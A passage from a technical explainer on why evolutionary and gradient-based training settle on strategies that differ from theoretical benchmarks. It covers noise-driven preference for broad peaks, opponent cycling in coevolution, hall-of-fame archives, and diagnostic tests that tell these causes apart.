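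Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, show the effect on fitness surfaces with only two weights. On one, fitness rises along a narrowing path. With a noise scale of 0.12, ES stopped where too many of its copies fell off the path, while ordinary gradient ascent followed the path to the end. On another, a ring of high fitness surrounds a small hole of zero fitness. With a noise scale of 0.16, ES placed its central network in the middle of the hole, because most of its copies then landed on the ring. With a scale of 0.002, it settled at the edge of the hole.

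The same can happen with a strategy from theory. Suppose an item is worth 1 to a bidder in a first-price auction, and the rival always bids 0.50. The best reply is a bid just above that, such as 0.501, which earns 0.499. If ES adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the bid, about half of the copies around 0.501 lose, and the average profit is only 0.23. The average is highest, at 0.39, around a bid of 0.58. ES would therefore bid 0.58, which earns 0.42 without noise, compared with 0.499 for the best reply. With a standard deviation of 0.005, it would bid about 0.51.

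A GA with the same mutations would stay closer to the benchmark. If a parent bids 0.501, half of its children would lose, but the GA would discard them. The best 20 of 1,000 children would all bid between 0.50 and 0.503.

A GA loses a narrow solution only if almost none of that solution's children keep its score. In the Deep GA, a parent has 50 children on average, so without an elite, a line of top-scoring networks lasts only if more than about one child in 50 keeps the score. Suppose half of the 20 parents score 200, but only one in 1,000 of their mutated children does, and the rest fail. The other ten parents score 190, and so do half of their children. The next generation will contain about 250 networks that score 190 and probably one or none that scores 200, so the better solution soon disappears. An elite would save one copy of it, but almost all of that copy's children would fail,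 so the search would continue from the networks that score 190.

Lehman and colleagues point out that methods like the GA favour robust solutions only indirectly, when mutations are strong and there is no elite. Their test on the humanoid fits this. They trained ten networks each with ES, the GA and the policy gradient method TRPO to a score of about 6,000. They then made 1,000 noisy copies of each network and compared the median copy's score with the original's. The ES networks kept much more of their score than the others. The GA's networks were the most fragile, even when the noise was as small as the mutations used to train them, about a ninth of the noise that ES used. Larger mutations had made the GA's training unstable.

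Policy gradient methods don't change the weights at random, so they can climb narrow peaks. Nisioti and colleagues suggest this is why the methods did better on HalfCheetah. But policy gradient methods take random actions during training, which can produce a similar preference for safer strategies. For example, an agent that sometimes takes a random step learns to walk further from a cliff edge than the best route requires.

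A preference for broad peaks can also help. On a surface with a row of small peaks before the highest one, ES with large noise passed over the small peaks, while gradient ascent got stuck on the first.

### Opponents that keep changing

In a game, a strategy's score depends on who it plays against. If both sides are evolving, a population can improve against its current opponents in every generation without getting closer to the equilibrium.

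In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose most of a population plays rock. Networks that play paper then win and take over, followed by networks that play scissors, and then rock is best again. A network that mixes the three moves equally breaks even against every opponent, so it never has the highest score and selection doesn't favour it.

Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, report that the first attempts to evolve competing robots all ended in cycles, with the robots abandoning and rediscovering the same strategies. To detect such cycles, they distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, and it is all that a rising fitness curve shows. Historical progress is improvement against opponents from earlier generations, and global progress is improvement against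 all possible opponents. Researchers can estimate global progress by testing a policy against opponents from separate runs.

The usual remedy is a hall of fame, an archive that stores the best network of every generation. In the version Nolfi and Pagliuca tested, a network's fitness is its average result against ten opponents drawn at random from the archive, so a network that beats only the latest opponents scores badly.

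In rock, paper, scissors, an archive with too much rock favours paper, which adds paper to the archive. The three moves become about equally common in the archive, although each new champion may still play only one move. Theory suggests the same for a large class of learning methods. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that in two-player zero-sum games, the average of all their past strategies converges to the equilibrium, while the latest strategy needs special methods to do so. A fair comparison with the equilibrium may therefore have to use the whole archive as one mixed strategy instead of the last champion.

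Nolfi and Pagliuca compared four methods on simulated predator and prey robots, all using ES as the underlying search. All four made global progress in the long run. The best one kept no archive of past opponents. It trained copies of some networks against ten strong opponents, tested them against the rest of the opposing population, and kept only the copies that did better there than existing networks.

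Klijn and Eiben (2021), in *A coevolutionary approach to deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, added a small hall of fame to the Deep GA and trained it on eight two-player Atari games. A network's fitness was its average score against the best networks of the last three generations, playing each opponent once from each side. After 200 million frames, they tested the evolved networks against an opponent that played at random. The GA did better than Ape-X DQN, a Q-learning method, on four of the eight games, though the DQN had trained on only 80 million frames. In Tennis, the GA scored −20.2, while a random player scored −3.6. Selecting networks for beating their recent predecessors evidently didn't teach them to beat a random player.

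Training also produced stalemates. In Pong, both paddles stopped at the same height and let the ball bounce between them for the rest of the game. In Boxing, both players stood still, so neither lost points. A lone mutant that attacks clumsily scores worse than one that does nothing, so the Boxing stalemate is also a deceptive trap. Larger mutations broke the stalemates in most games.

Gradient methods cycle too. Savcı (2026) notes in *GARIP* that plain gradient self-play, in which a policy trains against itself, circles the equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. Pulling the policy towards a running average of its past versions stops the circling, and Savcı proves that the latest policy then converges to the equilibrium if it starts close enough.

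With a different set-up, gradient training can come close to the equilibrium without such a correction. In *Deep Learning to Play Games*, Condorelli and Furlan (2024) trained two networks against each other on over a billion random games. Each network adjusted its weights to reduce its regret, given the other's strategy. The networks' strategies were very close to a Nash equilibrium in 98% of games with two actions per player and 85% of games with three. They learned more slowly when the only equilibrium required mixing actions at random, partly because a player who mixes gives up some payoff as soon as the opponent is slightly off the equilibrium.

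Condorelli and Furlan contrast their networks' results with the rule that Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé evolved, which often departs from the Nash equilibrium. But the networks minimised regret, which is zero only at an equilibrium, while the evolved agents competed for payoffs against a mixed population. The comparison therefore doesn't show that gradient-based learning finds equilibria and evolution doesn't.

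### Tests that tell the causes apart

Four tests can show which of these causes applies. The easiest is to score the benchmark strategy with the same fitness function and the same random draws as the evolved policy. If the benchmark scores lower, the search has found a better strategy for this fitness function, or it has exploited an error in the simulator, as with the spikes that Whitelam and colleagues found. If the scores are about equal, payoffs are probably flat. If the benchmark scores clearly higher, the search has failed to find it or keep it.

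The next test is to train the network to imitate the benchmark from examples, which shows whether it can represent the strategy. On the capped coin game, *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game* reports that a network with a single hidden layer of 30 units learned from examples to predict the exact value of each situation, with a typical error of less than 4 dollars. A small network can therefore represent at least an approximate solution. The imitating network's play also needs to be scored, because a small error in a bid can turn a win into a loss.

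If the imitation works, the researcher can start the population from that network and continue the search with the usual settings. If the population keeps the benchmark strategy, that strategy is stable and the original search could not reach it, as with deception. If the population moves away from it, the change in score helps explain why. The table lists what to expect from each cause.

| Cause | Benchmark's score with the same fitness function | Population started from the benchmark | Change that should help |
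|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark for a different problem | Lower than the evolved policy's | Leaves, and the score rises | A benchmark for the actual task |
| Flat payoffs | About the same | Drifts, with little change in score | More evaluations, shared draws |
| Deception | Clearly higher | Stays | Rewarding novelty |
| Mutation destroys the benchmark | Higher, but its mutated copies score badly | Leaves, and the best score falls | Smaller mutations |
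| Changing opponents | Depends on the opponents | May leave and come back | Testing against past opponents |

The last test is to change the population size, the horizon (the number of rounds in a run) and the number of evaluations, one at a time. If a larger population gets closer to the benchmark, the search was probably too small. If the search always settles on the same wrong strategy, deception is more likely. The horizon matters most when the benchmark assumes endless play. In the coin game, the best opening bet falls from all of the player's money to 12% of it as the game gets longer, so a policy that changes in the same way is responding to the task correctly.

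If noise or flat payoffs caused the gap, more evaluations should bring the policy closer to the benchmark. If they move it further away, the fitness function itself favours a different strategy, as in the betting example, where averaging wealth over more runs led the GA to bet more.
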